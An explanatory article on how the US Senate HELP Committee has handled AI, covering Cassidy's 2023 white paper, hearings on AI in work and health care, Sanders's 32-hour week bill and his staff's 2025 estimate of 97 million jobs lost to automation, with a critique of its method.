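# The Senate HELP Committee on AI: Cassidy's White Paper and Sanders's Jobs Report

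## The committee and Cassidy's white paper of September 2023

The US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) handles much of the federal law on medicines, schools and work. AI now affects all three, and the committee's two leading members disagree about what Congress should do. Bill Cassidy, a physician and a Republican from Louisiana, wants lawmakers to adapt existing laws to each use of AI. He set out that view in September 2023 in a white paper, a policy discussion document with no legal force. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, published a staff report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Sanders chaired the committee in 2023 and 2024 and Cassidy took over in 2025, so each published his document while the other was chair.

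### What the committee can reach

The Senate HELP Committee says it began in 1869 as the Committee on Education and now has 23 members, 12 Republicans and 11 Democrats. Its powers come from Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, which divides legislation among committees by subject. HELP's list has 20 entries, ranging from the broad "measures relating to education, labor, health, and public welfare" to narrower subjects such as biomedical research, public health, equal employment opportunity, individuals with disabilities, workplace safety, labor disputes, student loans, and wages and hours. AI is not on the list, so the committee can address it only through one of the listed subjects.

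Oleszek (2021) points out in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* that the rule names policy areas rather than agencies. Those areas still bring particular agencies before the committee. The agencies that matter for AI are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Education and Labor Departments, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which polices unfair labor practices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination.

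The Senate splits health policy awkwardly between HELP and the Finance Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Appointee Positions Requiring Senate Confirmation and Committees Handling Nominations* shows that HELP vets the FDA commissioner and the NIH director, while Finance vets the secretary of health and human services, to whom both report. Finance also has jurisdiction over the health programs under the Social Security Act, which it says include Medicare, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program. So HELP can rewrite the test that an AI diagnostic tool must pass before a hospital may buy it, and Finance decides how Medicare pays for the care. A third committee, Commerce, handles general technology policy. Rule XXV assigns it subjects including communications, consumer products and "science, engineering, and technology research and development and policy".

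A bill normally goes to the committee whose subject takes up the most space in the text. But any tax provision, however short, sends a bill to Finance, Oleszek explains, so a bill taxing companies that replace workers with machines would go there even if every other page dealt with labor law. Senators can agree to send one bill to two committees, but they rarely do. In 1988 they arranged for National Science Foundation bills to go first to HELP's predecessor and then to Commerce. HELP has more freedom in oversight, because Rule XXV requires it to study health, education, training and public welfare "on a comprehensive basis", so it can hold hearings on matters where it could not easily write the law.

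### Chairs, ranking members and their documents

The chair comes from the majority party, and the ranking member is the senior member of the minority. Under the committee rules for 2025 and 2026, which Cassidy had printed in the Congressional Record (2025), the chair calls additional meetings, presides over them, and takes approved bills to the full Senate. To approve a bill, a majority of the committee must be physically present, and most of those present must vote for it. Subpoenas also need a majority vote, but the committee may then let the chair issue them. Republicans have a 12-to-11 majority, so one Republican vote against a bill can defeat it if every Democrat also opposes it.

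A ranking member has no comparable control of the schedule, but the rules do guarantee some notice and a right of reply. When the committee files a formal report, the minority normally gets at least three business days to write dissenting views to include in it.

White papers and minority staff reports do not go through this procedure. One senator's staff writes the document, no one votes on it, and it binds no agency. A minority staff report carries the committee's name because the ranking member's staff work for the committee, but the other members may not agree with it. Senators can still use these documents to gather evidence, invite comment and prepare for a bill.

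### The case against one AI law

Cassidy was ranking member when he published *Exploring Congress' Framework for the Future of AI* on September 6, 2023. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas submitted it to the record of a subcommittee hearing that November, and that record, the Senate HELP Committee's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2024), includes the full text.

Cassidy treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose risks depend on how people use it, and he compares it to software. There is no federal department of software, he writes, "nor should there be." Separate bodies of law govern software in power plants, airplanes and X-ray machines. He wants the same sector-by-sector approach for AI, which means regulating it through the laws and agencies that already exist for each use. He thinks Congress should adapt those laws first and write new ones only where adapting the old ones is not enough.

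The white paper argues that a single AI law would stifle innovation by imposing one set of rules on very different products, and would entrench the companies that already lead the field. It cites one commentary for the first claim, by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and nothing for the second. Both claims are plausible, since a fixed compliance cost weighs more on a small firm than on a large one. But Cassidy offers no example of a general technology law that had these effects, and some of the existing laws he relies on are themselves general. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, for example, bans job discrimination in hospitals, banks and trucking firms alike.

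The argument therefore depends on how well existing laws work for AI. Most of the white paper examines those laws and finds problems with several.

### Medicines, devices and the sepsis figure

Drug companies included AI components in more than 100 applications to FDA in 2021, and Cassidy calls the agency's framework for testing new drugs "generally well-suited" to handling more of them. But he thinks FDA is short of computer scientists, biostatisticians and engineers, whom it struggles to recruit and keep.

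The FDA authorized 115 AI-enabled medical devices in 2021 and 91 in 2022 under a decades-old framework, in which Cassidy finds two basic faults.

How closely FDA examines a program before it is sold depends on whether it meets the legal definition of a medical device, whether it falls into an exemption that Congress wrote, and whether FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for that type of product. So two programs that do similar work in a clinic can face quite different checks.

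The other fault is that FDA reviews a product at one moment, while developers may keep retraining AI products on new data. By the time a doctor relies on a product, it may no longer be the one FDA examined. To address this, the agency ran a pilot program that certified software developers instead of their individual products. Since a December 2022 law, it has also accepted plans in which developers describe future changes in advance, and changes that stay within the plan need no new review. Cassidy thinks these efforts have raised more questions than they have settled. He says Congress "may need to consider" targeted updates but does not draft any.

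Changing products also make it harder to tell who is liable when a patient is harmed. The white paper lists the original developer, the most recent developer, the clinician, or someone else as possibilities, but does not choose among them. It says that doctors and hospitals need a predictable answer before they will adopt the tools.

Cassidy's example of misplaced trust in an algorithm is a program from the health-records company Epic that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He says the program correctly predicted sepsis just 7 percent of the time, and attributes this finding to the Journal of the American Medical Association. He misreads his source, which is a commentary in the sister journal JAMA Internal Medicine, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), and not the study it discusses.

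In the study, University of Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, reports that the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and that 12 percent of its alerts were right. Cassidy's 7 percent counts only the 183 sepsis patients whom the model flagged and whose clinicians had not given them antibiotics in time, so it shows roughly what the model added to what the doctors already knew. The model performed poorly, but it caught nearly five times as many sepsis cases as Cassidy's sentence implies. Part of the gap between the study and Epic's own, better results came from how each defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate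 than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis itself but objects that the company identified sepsis from billing codes alone.

Epic has since replaced the model, though more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They measured how well each version separates patients who develop sepsis from those who do not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. False alarms remained common. At a setting that catches 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Each health system had retuned the model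 on its own past patients before switching it on. This supports Cassidy's worry about one-time review better than his own statistic does, because a regulator who had examined the model at one site would have learned rather little about how it performs at the next.

### Insurance denials and health data

Cassidy expects AI to save insurers time and money, and cites an estimate that wider use could cut national health spending by 5 to 10 percent. He also cites two press investigations into insurers' use of algorithms to deny or limit care. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna used an algorithm to reject thousands of claims at a time without reading them. The health news site STAT reported on an algorithm that UnitedHealth used to decide how long patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, should receive care. Cassidy writes that Congress "must ensure"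 that insurers do not use AI to deny people the care they need. But the Finance Committee has jurisdiction over Medicare, so HELP could investigate the UnitedHealth case more easily than it could legislate on it.

The white paper finds a privacy gap in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA, the main federal law on medical records. HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle data for them, but it does not always cover health information that people give to an app. Developers train AI on both covered and uncovered data. AI can also identify people from records that have had the names removed. Cassidy asks whether Congress should protect health data outside HIPAA but does not answer the question.

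### Schools and workplaces

The education chapter discusses law the least. Cassidy sees promise in AI tutors such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, in help with grading and lesson plans, and in Georgia State University's use of data to spot students at risk of dropping out. His main fear is that students will let AI write their essays or construct their proofs and never learn to do it themselves. He suggests assignments that counter this, such as having students criticize an argument written by an AI. He mentions that New York City's schools banned ChatGPT from their devices and networks in January 2023, but he proposes no federal rule. He asks what the federal, state and local roles should be.

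Employers can log keystrokes, track eye movements and film their staff, and Cassidy writes that federal law is "largely silent" on worker surveillance. Courts have allowed monitoring where the employer has a valid business purpose. A few states, including California, New York and West Virginia, limit it, mostly in places like changing rooms. Cassidy also describes the benefits of AI at work. The British retailer Marks & Spencer reported 80 percent fewer workplace incidents after it installed a camera system that spots unsafe behavior at a distribution center. In a study of generative AI at work, employees who used it became 14 percent more productive on average. These gains are real, but they aren't relevant to whether workers should have a say over the monitoring.

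Existing law reaches furthest in hiring. Nearly 80 percent of employers use some AI or automation in recruitment, according to the white paper. Title VII forbids intentional discrimination, and it can also forbid a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group. The second kind of claim, called disparate impact, suits algorithms well because it doesn't require proof of intent. The Americans with Disabilities Act also bans tests that tend to screen out disabled applicants, unless the employer can show that the test is related to the job and necessary to the business. A video-interview program that marks people down for avoiding eye contact could violate the act by rejecting autistic applicants. Violations are hard to prove in practice because it is hard to tell how such a system turned its inputs into a ranking. Cassidy reports the debate over whether these laws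 are enough without taking a side.

### Job loss

The white paper treats job displacement, the loss of jobs to machines, as an old fear that has returned. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that 300 million full-time jobs worldwide could be at risk of automation, and a World Economic Forum forecast that technology would displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and might create 97 million new ones.

These figures measure different things. Goldman Sachs estimated how much work AI could perform or speed up, and expressed that exposure as a number of jobs. The Forum's 85 million counts only the jobs it expected to be lost. Including the jobs it expected to be created, it forecast a net gain of 12 million. Neither organization's figures are specific to the United States.

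Cassidy gives several reasons for expecting slow change. He expects much of the job loss to come through attrition, with employers not replacing people who retire or leave. Sixty percent of today's workers hold jobs that did not exist in the 1940s. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected industrialized countries to have more openings than workers for two decades. Truck driving has survived frequent predictions that it would disappear. In 2022, 8.4 million Americans worked in jobs related to trucking, and according to a 2019 federal audit, widespread use of driverless trucks was still years or decades away.

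Some of this is weaker than it looks. Attrition protects current workers but not the people the employer would have hired next. The Forum's forecast and the MIT report both date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Cassidy himself cites research showing that forecasters fail to predict even the most common job titles of the coming decades, which is as good a reason to doubt the 97 million new jobs as the 300 million at risk. The remedy he discusses is retraining, and he cites other senators' bills that would fund grants for workers who lose their jobs to automation and extend federal student aid to short job-training courses.

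### The questions and four replies

The white paper closes with nearly 80 questions and does not include a bill. Some questions are technical, such as how FDA could use outside experts. Others are more fundamental, including who should be liable for an unsafe algorithm, how fast AI is displacing jobs, and whether Congress should do anything about that displacement. Cassidy asked for comments by September 22, sixteen days after publication. Comments that four organizations submitted on the last day show where the approach did and did not find support.

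Hospitals came closest to endorsing the white paper's position. The American Hospital Association's *AHA RFI Response to Congress' Framework for the Future of AI* (2023) backs a sector-specific approach, repeats the comparison with software, and agrees that a one-size-fits-all law could stifle innovation. But it makes a large exception for systems that diagnose patients or recommend treatment. It says these raise problems of privacy, accountability, bias and consent that the device framework does not address, even with FDA's newer guidance on software. The hospitals' support for existing law is therefore weakest for the systems that affect patients most directly.

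The Software & Information Industry Association (2023), which represents more than 450 companies, wrote mainly about education. It also wants guardrails that depend on use, with tailored requirements for the systems that pose the highest risk to safety and rights, and it points to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework as a foundation. Cassidy's white paper notes state AI laws but does not propose to displace them, whereas the association asks for a federal law that would override them so that companies do not face a patchwork. It accepts that education is different because states and districts run the schools. Its request is in some tension with the sector-by-sector idea, since a federal law that replaced general state AI laws would have to be fairly general itself.

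Universities did not take a side in the argument. Jester, Boroughs and Davidson (2023), writing for the Association of American Universities and its 69 US members, asked for more federal money for AI research, including research on ethics and social effects. They also offered to assemble a roundtable of campus experts.

The main dissent came from the National Health Law Program (2023), a public interest law firm that represents people with low incomes. It objects first to Cassidy's definition of AI as machines "exhibiting human-like intelligent capabilities". The firm wants any law to cover every technology that makes or assists a decision, including simple programs that follow fixed rules. Its example is Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. In 2023 many states' computer systems wrongly checked eligibility by household rather than by person, so eligible children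 lost coverage when a parent's could not be renewed automatically. Some states did not know that their systems worked this way. Under Cassidy's definition, such programs might be overlooked because they do not seem intelligent.

The National Health Law Program also wants Congress to set a minimum standard for all uses of AI in public benefits. The Constitution's guarantee of due process already entitles people to understand and contest decisions about their benefits. The firm argues that Congress should make this the minimum and require agencies to tell people when AI played a part, what criteria it used and how to appeal. It also asks for continual testing and for privacy protection that goes beyond HIPAA. Cassidy would let each agency decide how to provide such safeguards. The firm responds that AI frameworks tend to turn safeguards into recommendations, and that a person who has wrongly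 lost coverage needs an enforceable right.

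## Hearings on AI at work and in health care, 2023 and 2024

As chair, Sanders left AI to two subcommittees in 2023. They held hearings on October 31 and November 8, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Senators at both hearings heard assurances that people would make the decisions, with software advising them. At the second, they also heard about a patient whom this arrangement had failed.

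### AI and the future of work

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, chaired the October hearing of the Subcommittee on Employment and Workplace Safety. In the official record, the Senate HELP Committee's *AI and the Future of Work* (2024), he opens by saying he hopes to show that "there is nothing to be afraid of in this future." He said people call a plumber because the plumber knows how to use the wrench, and AI will likewise need skilled workers to direct it. Mike Braun of Indiana, the senior Republican, had run a business for 37 years and worried that Congress would stifle a useful technology. But he said he had never seen the makers of a product give so many warnings about it, and he wanted some common-sense rules.

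Most of the witnesses had a commercial interest in AI. Workday sells software that employers use to recruit and manage staff. Accenture, a consulting firm, was investing $3 billion in its data and AI business. Bradford Newman, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, represents AI developers. Tyrance Billingsley runs Black Tech Street, a Tulsa organization that works with Microsoft to bring Black workers into cybersecurity. No union testified, although Hickenlooper had said including workers in the conversation was perhaps the most important point of the day.

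Mary Kate Morley Ryan of Accenture presented the most data. Her firm and the World Economic Forum had split 867 occupations into more than 19,000 tasks and estimated how far large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could automate or assist with each. She expected the models to affect about 40 percent of all working hours. They could automate 81 percent of credit clerks' working time and 60 percent of bank tellers'.

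Morley Ryan denied that this meant replacing 40 percent of the work. Her example was a customer service job with 13 tasks, of which AI could fully automate four and help with five, leaving four mainly to people. The job survives in this example, but if software takes over four tasks and speeds up five more, a company can answer the same number of calls with fewer staff. She asked Congress to renew the main federal job-training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, and use it to expand training in generative AI.

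Josh Lannin spoke for Workday, whose software handled nearly one in four US job openings in April 2023. He wanted employers to hire for skills rather than degrees and asked for better federal data on which skills are in demand. Workday also supported new regulation of AI in decisions about hiring, promotion and firing. Lannin said the company already treated such tools as high-risk and designed them so that a person always made the final decision.

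Billingsley proposed a "social contract" on how employers and workers may use AI, and extra training for communities that earlier technologies had left behind. His most concrete request was for funding, including $4 billion for a program of regional technology hubs. The government had recently named a Tulsa consortium, which his organization helps lead, as one of these hubs.

Newman had the most detailed plan for regulation. In 2018 he had helped the office of Rick Nolan, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota, draft an AI Data Protection Act, but Nolan left Congress before he could introduce it. The draft would have:

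- barred employers from relying solely on AI for employment decisions;
- required covered companies to appoint a chief AI officer;
- given workers 60 days' notice before AI displaced them, and set up a federal program to retrain them;
- created a federal AI board with five members, drawn from industry, labor, data science and law.

Newman shared several of Cassidy's premises. He called himself "anti-regulation," wanted rules for particular uses rather than for the technology as a whole, and feared that heavy compliance costs would drive out all but the largest firms. But he thought no existing law adequately protected workers and existing agencies lacked the money and training to oversee AI. He also wanted federal rules to replace the growing patchwork of state and local ones, and he singled out New York City's law on hiring tools as confusing and expensive to follow.

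Newman was also the witness most worried about job displacement. He expected AI to leave fewer jobs for lawyers, paralegals and office staff, many of whom would not find work again with the skills they had. Tim Kaine of Virginia compared the retraining program to federal aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. In his experience, more people lost their jobs to technology than to trade, though those who lost them to trade had someone to blame.

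Bob Casey of Pennsylvania promoted two bills of his own. The No Robot Bosses Act would make employers disclose when and how they use automated systems to make decisions about workers and applicants, and would limit how AI may manage staff. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would restrict surveillance. Disclosure matters because a manager could comply with Newman's ban on sole reliance by approving every ranking the software produced, and a rejected applicant would have no way of knowing.

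The same subcommittee took up worker training again at a hearing on September 25, 2024. Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired it, said that some employers were reluctant to pay for courses that might soon be out of date (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper Chairs Senate Hearing on Training Workers on AI*, 2024). He promoted his Lifelong Learning Act, a bill to fund training for current and future workers. Ken Meyer, a human resources director, called AI literacy a must-have skill in nearly every role (Smith, *Senate Panel Hears SHRM Testimony on the Need for Greater AI Literacy*, 2024). The other witnesses came from LinkedIn and two organizations that promote AI education.

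### Jim's eighteen days of coverage

The Subcommittee on Primary Health and Retirement Security held the November 2023 hearing. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who gives free legal help to older people in Wisconsin, told the senators about a client she called Jim.

Jim was 81 and had a chronic lung disease. He was having chemotherapy for lymphoma when he went into the hospital in May 2023 with pneumonia caused by COVID-19. Until then he had looked after himself. His doctors sent him to a nursing facility for 30 days of daily therapy. His insurer's contractor used a program that compared him with millions of other patients and predicted that he would need 14.2 to 17.8 days. On day 16 the insurer denied further coverage, and payment stopped two days later.

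Jim could not swallow safely, his oxygen levels were too low, and he could not climb the three steps to his front door. According to his records, he was "currently not safe to return home with wife." He left on day 25 because he was afraid of the bill, which would have been more than $3,600 for the full 30 days. His family appealed twice and eventually won, but by then he had missed the care, his health had suffered, and relatives had taken time off work to look after him.

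In her written statement in the Senate HELP Committee's record, Huberty identified the program as naviHealth's nH Predict, the tool examined in the news investigation of UnitedHealth that Cassidy had cited. The companies that run it say that the prediction is only a guide and that human reviewers make every final decision. Huberty answered that, if so, people who had never met Jim had ignored his records. In her experience, reviewers looked closely at a case only after the patient appealed. She added that some reviewers were uneasy about having to keep to the predicted dates.

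One case cannot show how often the program is wrong, but Huberty also gave broader figures. Her agency had gone from seeing one or two such denials a year to one or two a week, and it won 90 percent of its appeals, though people who seek out a lawyer probably have stronger cases than those who don't. She also said the algorithm was producing "hundreds of thousands" of wrong denials nationally, but she inferred this from the 30.8 million people in Medicare Advantage, not from a count.

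Huberty's point about appeals holds up better. She cited a 2018 report by a federal inspector general as finding that patients appealed only 1 percent of denials and won 75 percent of those appeals. If insurers review a denial carefully only after an appeal, almost no denied patients get a careful review. An insurer that loses at a federal hearing pays only what it already owed, so a wrong denial costs it little. Huberty wanted patients to be able to see how the algorithm works and to be compensated when it is wrong, and she wanted penalties for insurers and their contractors. When Senator Roger Marshall asked the panel what Congress should avoid doing, she said she feared it would do nothing.

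Most of the action since then has come from outside the HELP Committee, which has little power over Medicare. Six days after the hearing, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed some of their claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's stay, but must consider the patient's own condition and may not end coverage on the prediction alone. This guidance is close to what the companies said they were already doing, so its effect depends on whether anyone checks how reviewers reach their decisions. Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician make any denial on medical grounds, but federal law keeps most state insurance rules from applying to Medicare Advantage.

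### Viruses, data and nurses

Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, worried that AI might help someone recreate an extinct virus such as smallpox, or design a new one that could start a pandemic. To do either, a person would have to turn a digital design into physical genetic material, which companies make to order. Many of these companies already screened their orders and customers, but no law required it, and those that did bore a cost their competitors avoided. Biden's executive order was to require screening only for buyers with federal funding. Inglesby asked Congress to extend the requirement to every buyer in the country.

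Inglesby also wanted developers of high-risk models to test them for biological dangers and a federal agency to audit the results. He thought this was most urgent for openly released models, since no one can recall them afterward. Biden's executive order required companies to report such tests but not to run them. Executive orders are also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

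Kenneth Mandl of Boston Children's Hospital wanted to measure how AI performs after hospitals start using it. He said that testing large language models before release is not enough, because no one fully understands how they produce their answers. The government had spent $48 billion on electronic health records, and a recent rule required those systems to export data in a common format. Researchers could use that data to monitor AI, drugs and devices. This would address the weakness Cassidy had found in the FDA's one-time reviews. Mandl also wanted data from poorer clinics, because algorithms trained only on patients of wealthy hospitals may serve others badly.

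Keith Sale, a throat surgeon and executive at the University of Kansas Health System, said AI had reduced his paperwork. Electronic records had added two to four hours of typing to the end of his clinic day. He now used a program that drafted notes from the conversation at each visit, which left him 30 to 45 minutes of editing. The program made mistakes, once writing gallstones instead of tonsillitis, but he could trace each statement in the notes back to the conversation. Sale did not expect AI to replace nurses, because hospitals were already short of them.

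National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, did not testify but disagreed in a written statement for the record. It said that the country has enough nurses, and that 1.2 million people with active licenses have stopped working as nurses, many because of unsafe conditions. It described a Michigan hospital where an automated system for handing over patients did not show that some had COVID-19. The union wanted hospitals to prove that a tool is safe before using it, and nurses to have the right to overrule the software and to bargain over whether to adopt it. Sale's account doesn't refute this, because a doctor who chooses and edits his own tool is in a very different position from a nurse whose employer imposes one.

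### The 32-hour week

Sanders's own priority was sharing the gains from technology. In March 2024 he introduced a bill to shorten the standard workweek from 40 hours to 32 with no loss of pay, and on March 14 he held a full committee hearing on the bill. This time a union leader, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, testified.

The bill would amend the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets federal overtime rules. According to *Punching In* (Areas Munhoz, 2024), the change would take four years, after which covered workers would earn overtime beyond 32 hours a week or eight hours a day. Longer weeks would remain legal but cost employers more. Someone who earns $1,000 for 40 hours now makes $25 an hour. The same pay for 32 hours comes to $31.25 an hour, and with overtime at time and a half, a 40-hour week would cost the employer $1,375.

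Sanders argues in the Senate HELP Committee's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Enact a 32-Hour Workweek* that American workers are over 400 percent more productive than in the 1940s, and that the gains from AI must not go only to executives and shareholders. Juliet Schor, a sociologist who led research on trials of a four-day week, makes a similar case in *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024). She points out that Congress has not shortened the standard week since the 1938 law, and that full-time workers still average 41.9 hours.

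Medill on the Hill's *Sanders presses for 32-hour workweek in new bill and hearing* (2024) reports that Sanders also claimed the average worker earns almost $50 a week less, after inflation, than fifty years ago. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Schor testified that average weekly hours have fallen slightly since 1950, and people who work fewer hours earn less per week even if their hourly pay holds steady.

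Cassidy objected that a 32-hour week would force employers to hire more people to do the same work and that they would pass the cost on to customers. Opponents also warned that companies would move jobs abroad and that the United States could lose its place as the wealthiest nation, according to Recruiting News Network's *Is US Ready for 32-Hour Workweek*. Sanders pointed to France's 35-hour week and to companies that had maintained or raised productivity after cutting hours, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders Introduces Legislation to Reduce Workweek to 32 Hours*.

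Those companies chose a shorter week, presumably because they thought it would suit them, but a law would also cover employers whose work is hard to do in fewer hours. A hospital that keeps one nurse on a ward around the clock needs 4.2 nurses working 40 hours a week, or 5.25 working 32. Elsewhere, each hour of work would have to produce 25 percent more to keep output steady. The study of generative AI that Cassidy's white paper cited found a productivity gain of 14 percent.

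Sanders can reply that productivity has risen far more than 25 percent since Congress set the 40-hour week, but today's wages, prices and profits already reflect that growth. Employers would have to pay for shorter hours through further productivity growth, higher prices or lower profits. Sanders wanted much of the money to come from profits, so the bill is as much about who gets the income as about how long people work. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025.

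## The October 2025 report on 100 million jobs: method, result and criticism

On October 6, 2025, Sanders, then ranking member of the Senate HELP Committee, released the minority staff's report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. His staff used ChatGPT to estimate that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, and they called the replacement workforce "artificial labor." The estimate gave Sanders a large number to support his case for sharing the gains from technology.

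### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff started from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. It had detailed tasks for 774 occupations, 15,638 tasks in all. They asked GPT-4.1, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, whether software, robots or other machines could automate each task in the next ten years. The model chose from four answers: no, yes with a person still involved, partly, or fully.

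The staff then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving tasks that O*NET classifies as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the occupation's 2023 employment, and added up the results.

Imagine an occupation with a million workers, four core tasks and two supplemental ones. Suppose a fully automatable task scores 1, a partly automatable one 0.5, and one that no machine can do 0. (These values are illustrative.) If the core tasks score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the supplemental tasks 0.5 and 0, the occupation's score is:

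(2 × 3 + 0.5) / (2 × 4 + 2) = 6.5 / 10 = 65%

If the share of workers displaced equals the score, 650,000 people lose their jobs.

The example uses invented values because the staff published neither the values of their four classes nor the rule that turned scores into job losses. Both choices greatly affect the result. The same ratings give 525,000 lost jobs if a partly automatable task scores 0.25 instead of 0.5, and 400,000 if only fully automatable tasks count. The class for tasks that still involve a person is especially awkward because any score above zero counts some of that person's work as a lost job.

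### The occupations

The staff listed the 20 occupations with the largest losses. These are some of them:

| Occupation | Share of jobs replaced | Jobs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3.31 million |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2.46 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | 0.99 million |
| Software developers | 54% | 0.92 million |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | 1.03 million |
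| Registered nurses | 40% | 1.31 million |
| Home health aides | 40% | 1.57 million |
| Personal care aides | 25% | 0.97 million |

The 20 occupations with published results account for about 32 million jobs, a third of the total. The other 65 million jobs are spread over 754 occupations whose results the staff did not publish.

The staff appear to have counted home health and personal care aides twice. In the published rows, dividing the jobs replaced by the percentage replaced gives a workforce of about 3.9 million for each occupation. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which supplied the employment figures, publishes a single figure of about that size for the two combined. Counting these workers twice would add between 1 million and 1.6 million jobs to the total. That is a small error next to 97 million, but nobody outside the staff can check the unpublished rows for others like it.

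### What the companies told investors

The staff also read earnings calls, financial filings and presentations from large employers. For seven of these companies, they compared what executives said about AI with layoffs, profits and executive pay.

Two of the statements are good evidence that managers expect to need fewer people. JPMorgan Chase told investors that its operations staff, who were using new AI tools, would shrink by about 10 percent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce in the next few years, though he also expected some kinds of work to need more people. Jassy's forecast is stronger evidence than a chatbot's rating of the same jobs because he can act on it.

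The layoffs in the next column are not clearly connected to the quotations. Amazon's 27,000 layoffs date back to 2022, but Jassy wrote his message in 2025. Meta's quotation is about superintelligence and Microsoft's is about investing in AI, and neither mentions jobs. UnitedHealth expected AI to direct more than half of its calls "to the best resource," meaning it would route them. The staff's executive summary omits those last four words, which makes AI seem to be handling the calls itself.

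The examples of United Parcel Service (UPS) and Walmart come closer to showing that automation affected jobs. UPS said that technology and automation had helped it deliver the same volume as a year earlier with three million fewer hours of work. But it announced its 20,000 job cuts for 2025 as it prepared to carry fewer parcels for Amazon. Walmart cut 70,000 jobs in five years while its revenue grew by $150 billion, and it had automated more than half of the volume in its fulfillment centers. Automation probably explains some of Walmart's job cuts. To say how much, the staff would have needed to compare Walmart with similar retailers that automated less, or find out which tasks the machines took over.

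The report also quotes companies that sell automation. Artisan urges employers to "stop hiring humans," and Aurora told investors that its driverless trucks could cut customers' driver costs by about 24 to 40 percent. These are sales pitches that show what the sellers hope to do.

### From tasks to jobs

The estimate depends mostly on the step from tasks to jobs. A task score translates directly into lost jobs only if it reflects how long each task takes, if employers can combine the leftover tasks into fewer full jobs, and if customers buy no more of the service when it gets cheaper. A call center may come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a hospital ward does not, because a nurse whose paperwork takes half as long still has to be there when a patient stops breathing.

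The staff also left out cost. They used GPT-4.1 to rate what machines could do, but a restaurant owner will only buy a machine if it is cheaper than the workers and fits in the kitchen. The 97 million is also a gross figure, with no allowance for new jobs. The staff responded to this last objection by arguing that a factory worker can't retrain as a programmer if artificial labor takes the programming job too. They also cited research finding that automation destroyed more jobs than it created between 1987 and 2016. This is a serious argument, and it applies better to a general-purpose technology than to a single-purpose machine such as a loom. But it is a reason to expect fewer new jobs, and the staff did not estimate how many fewer.

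The method builds on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers assessed 19,265 O*NET tasks and also gave core tasks double weight in their occupation scores. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Their main measure of exposure, E1 + 0.5 × E2, counts a task fully if a chatbot alone could do this (E1) and half if someone would first have to build extra software (E2). It averaged 30 percent across occupations when people rated the tasks and 34 percent when GPT-4 did.

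Unlike Sanders's staff, the earlier researchers published their weights. They treated the human ratings as their main results and compared GPT-4's ratings with them. The human raters and GPT-4 put a task in the same class about 66 percent of the time. The researchers also found that GPT-4's ratings changed with the wording of the instructions. Sanders's staff reported no human ratings or range of error and did not print the exact instructions they gave the model.

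The exposure measure used by Eloundou and colleagues does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and they made no prediction about timing. They warned that most of their analysis fails if tasks poorly describe how people do their jobs. Sanders's staff went further by asking about automation within ten years instead of time saved.

The two studies also differ on whose jobs are most affected. In the earlier one, exposure tends to rise with pay, and manual work is barely exposed. Food preparation workers and dishwashers belong to a group that averaged 6 percent. Fast food workers top the Senate list because the staff asked about every kind of machine. That was a reasonable question, but it means the earlier study's human ratings don't support the largest entry on the list.

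### Critics and defenders

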